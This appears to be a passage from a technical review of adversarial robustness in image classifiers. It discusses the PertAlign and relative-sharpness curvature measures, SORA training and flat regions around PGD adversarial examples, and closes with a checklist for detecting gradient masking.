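Teymourian and colleagues wanted a warning that needs almost no extra computation. Their measure, PertAlign, is the cosine between the gradient used to construct the perturbation and the gradient at the perturbed image. Training already computes the first gradient for the attack and nearly all of the second for the weight update.

To see how PertAlign relates to curvature, let *g* be the first gradient and α*v* the perturbation. If the loss is quadratic, the second gradient is *g* + α*Hv*. The part of *Hv* along *g* changes only the gradient's length. The perpendicular part, $(Hv)_\perp$, turns the gradient by an angle of about $\alpha\|(Hv)_\perp\|/\|g\|$. Because the cosine of a small angle θ is about $1-\theta^2/2$,

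$$1-\text{PertAlign}\approx\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\|(Hv)_\perp\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

PertAlign misses curvature that lengthens the gradient without changing its direction. Suppose the Hessian *H* has rows (5, 3) and (3, 5), the gradient *g* is (1, 1), and the step *v* is along *g*. Then *Hv* points the same way as *g*, so PertAlign is exactly 1, even though the curvature along *v* is 8, the largest eigenvalue of *H*. Because adversarial fine-tuning brings the gradient closer to the top eigenvector, it can raise PertAlign without lowering the top eigenvalue. The measure is more suitable for monitoring one training run than for comparing networks.

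In one CIFAR-10 run, PertAlign and gradient alignment both began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. The training method SORA uses the same two gradients to choose the length of the next step. It shortens the step when the slope along the perturbation is falling quickly, because the loss may then peak before the perturbation reaches its maximum allowed size.

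On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.4% for plain FGSM training and 1.9% for N-FGSM. Replacing SORA's adaptive step with a fixed one reduced accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%. Each method used one set of hyperparameters for all datasets, which favours methods that need little tuning.

### Relative sharpness

Walter and colleagues studied a measure called relative sharpness, which concerns the weights of the last layer. That layer computes the logits as *z* = *w*φ, where φ is the vector of features it receives. For a single image, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights of class *j* is $(p_j-y_j)\varphi$. Differentiating again removes the label $y_j$, because it doesn't depend on the weights, and gives $p_j(1-p_j)\,\varphi\varphi^\top$. The trace of $\varphi\varphi^\top$ is $\|\varphi\|^2$. Adding up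 the classes and multiplying by the squared length of the weights gives the relative sharpness:

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\|\varphi\|^2\sum_j p_j(1-p_j).$$

The three factors represent weight size, feature size and confidence. The factor $\|w\|^2$ is there so that doubling the features and halving the weights leaves κ the same.

For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the confidence factor is 0.49. If $\|w\|^2=4$ and $\|\varphi\|^2=10$, then κ is about 20. Doubling the weights raises κ to 38, but making the original weights ten times as large lowers it to 0.36, because the confidence factor then shrinks much faster than the squared weights grow. Walter and colleagues state a lemma that a broad class of sharpness measures vanishes under such scaling. The lemma's conclusion holds for κ, but the lemma is too broad as printed, because the length of the weights alone satisfies its condition and yet grows.

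The formula for κ doesn't depend on the true label, and neither does the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the full input Hessian of the loss for a piecewise-linear network away from its kinks. If the network assigns the wrong class a probability of 0.999 for one image and the right class the same probability for another, both images have the same confidence factor. Low curvature at a point therefore can't show that the prediction there is right.

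### Flat regions around adversarial examples

Walter and colleagues measured κ at each of ten PGD steps at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. It rose to a sharp peak and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. The peak marks the decision boundary, where the probabilities are most evenly divided. With two classes, the confidence factor falls from 0.5 at the boundary to 0.002 at a probability of 0.999. They call the flat region beyond the boundary the "Uncanny Valley". They also found the pattern in a WideResNet when they estimated sharpness for four earlier layers on 500 images.

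This result is partly due to the attack. PGD keeps raising the loss after the prediction has changed, so it ends far inside the wrong class. DeepFool is designed to stop just past the boundary, so its adversarial examples should be close to the peak in κ.

A threshold on κ separated clean images from adversarial examples with 92% accuracy for the WideResNet. Walter and colleagues present this as a preliminary result. An attacker who knew the threshold could stop at a point where κ has a typical value, so accuracy may be lower against adaptive attacks.

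### What flatness still guarantees

Walter and colleagues also defend flatness as a local property. Suppose the earlier layers lengthen any change in the input by at most a factor *L*, the features have length at least ρ, and there are *K* classes and *q* features. For inputs of length at most 1, they state that a perturbation of length δ raises the loss by at most

$$\frac{\delta^2L^2}{2\rho^2}\,\kappa+\frac{\delta^3KqL^6}{24\rho^3}.$$

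A smaller κ shrinks the first term but not the second, so the guaranteed radius stays finite even at κ = 0. With ten classes, 512 features, ρ = 1 and a permitted rise of 0.1, that radius is 0.078 for *L* = 1 and 0.0008 for *L* = 10. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound as a tight guarantee.

The bound also leaves out the slope at each image, because it assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss. But at a minimum, the slopes only have to average to zero over the images. An earlier step of the proof includes the slope as the term $(L\delta/\rho)\,\|w\|\,\|p-y\|\,\|\varphi\|$, which is the only term that depends on the true label. It is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. With this term restored, flatness does limit how quickly the loss can rise near an image.

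Their experiments support a local effect of this kind. They ran a weak attack of 25 steps with a total Euclidean length of 0.025, and evaluated networks with scaled logits along its path. The loss rose less at larger scales. At a scale of 50, the loss on an example image stayed nearly constant until a "take-off point" and then rose suddenly. Images with lower κ generally had wider flat regions, though the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

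The linear example from the first table shows why the benefit is limited. The loss has risen by 0.1 at a distance of 0.33 when the scale is 1, 0.77 when it is 10 and 0.98 when it is 100. Predictions are guaranteed not to change within these flat regions, but scaling can extend the regions only as far as the decision boundary, which stays at a distance of 1.

Comparisons between networks give less support to flatness as a measure of robustness. Walter and colleagues report that an adversarially trained ResNet had flat regions about 20 times as wide as an ordinary one's, but a similar Hessian trace (1.0 compared with 0.6). The factor of 20 is rough, because it is also the ratio between the lengths of the two attacks they used. They attribute the similar traces to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.

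### A checklist

These checks should use one random sample of correctly classified test images, chosen before any measurement.

1. Measure curvature at several step sizes, from a small fraction of the perturbation budget up to all of it, and record the loss at each distance along the gradient's sign. A loss that rises and then falls again within the budget suggests catastrophic overfitting.
2. Measure away from the clean images as well. Compute gradient alignment at random points within the budget, and curvature at each step of a PGD attack. If curvature peaks partway along the attack, the value at the clean image describes only its immediate surroundings.
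3. Multiply and divide the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, and repeat the curvature measurement and the PGD attack each time. Count the gradient entries that are exactly zero. If accuracy under PGD depends strongly on the scale, the gradients are masked at some scales, and the lowest accuracy is the best estimate. If the scale also changes which of two networks has lower curvature, a difference in confidence may explain the original ranking.
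4. Attack the same images with AutoAttack and with a loss based on logit differences. Include adversarial examples found at other scales. An image counts as robust only if it survives every attack.
5. Run a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack or SPSA, with any randomness in the network switched off, and compare the results image by image. If it often succeeds where the gradient attacks failed, the gradients are misleading.
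6. Raise the ℓ∞ budget until it reaches half of the pixel range. At that budget an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so only images from one class can survive a perfect attack. If accuracy on a balanced ten-class sample stays above 10%, the attack is missing adversarial examples that certainly exist.
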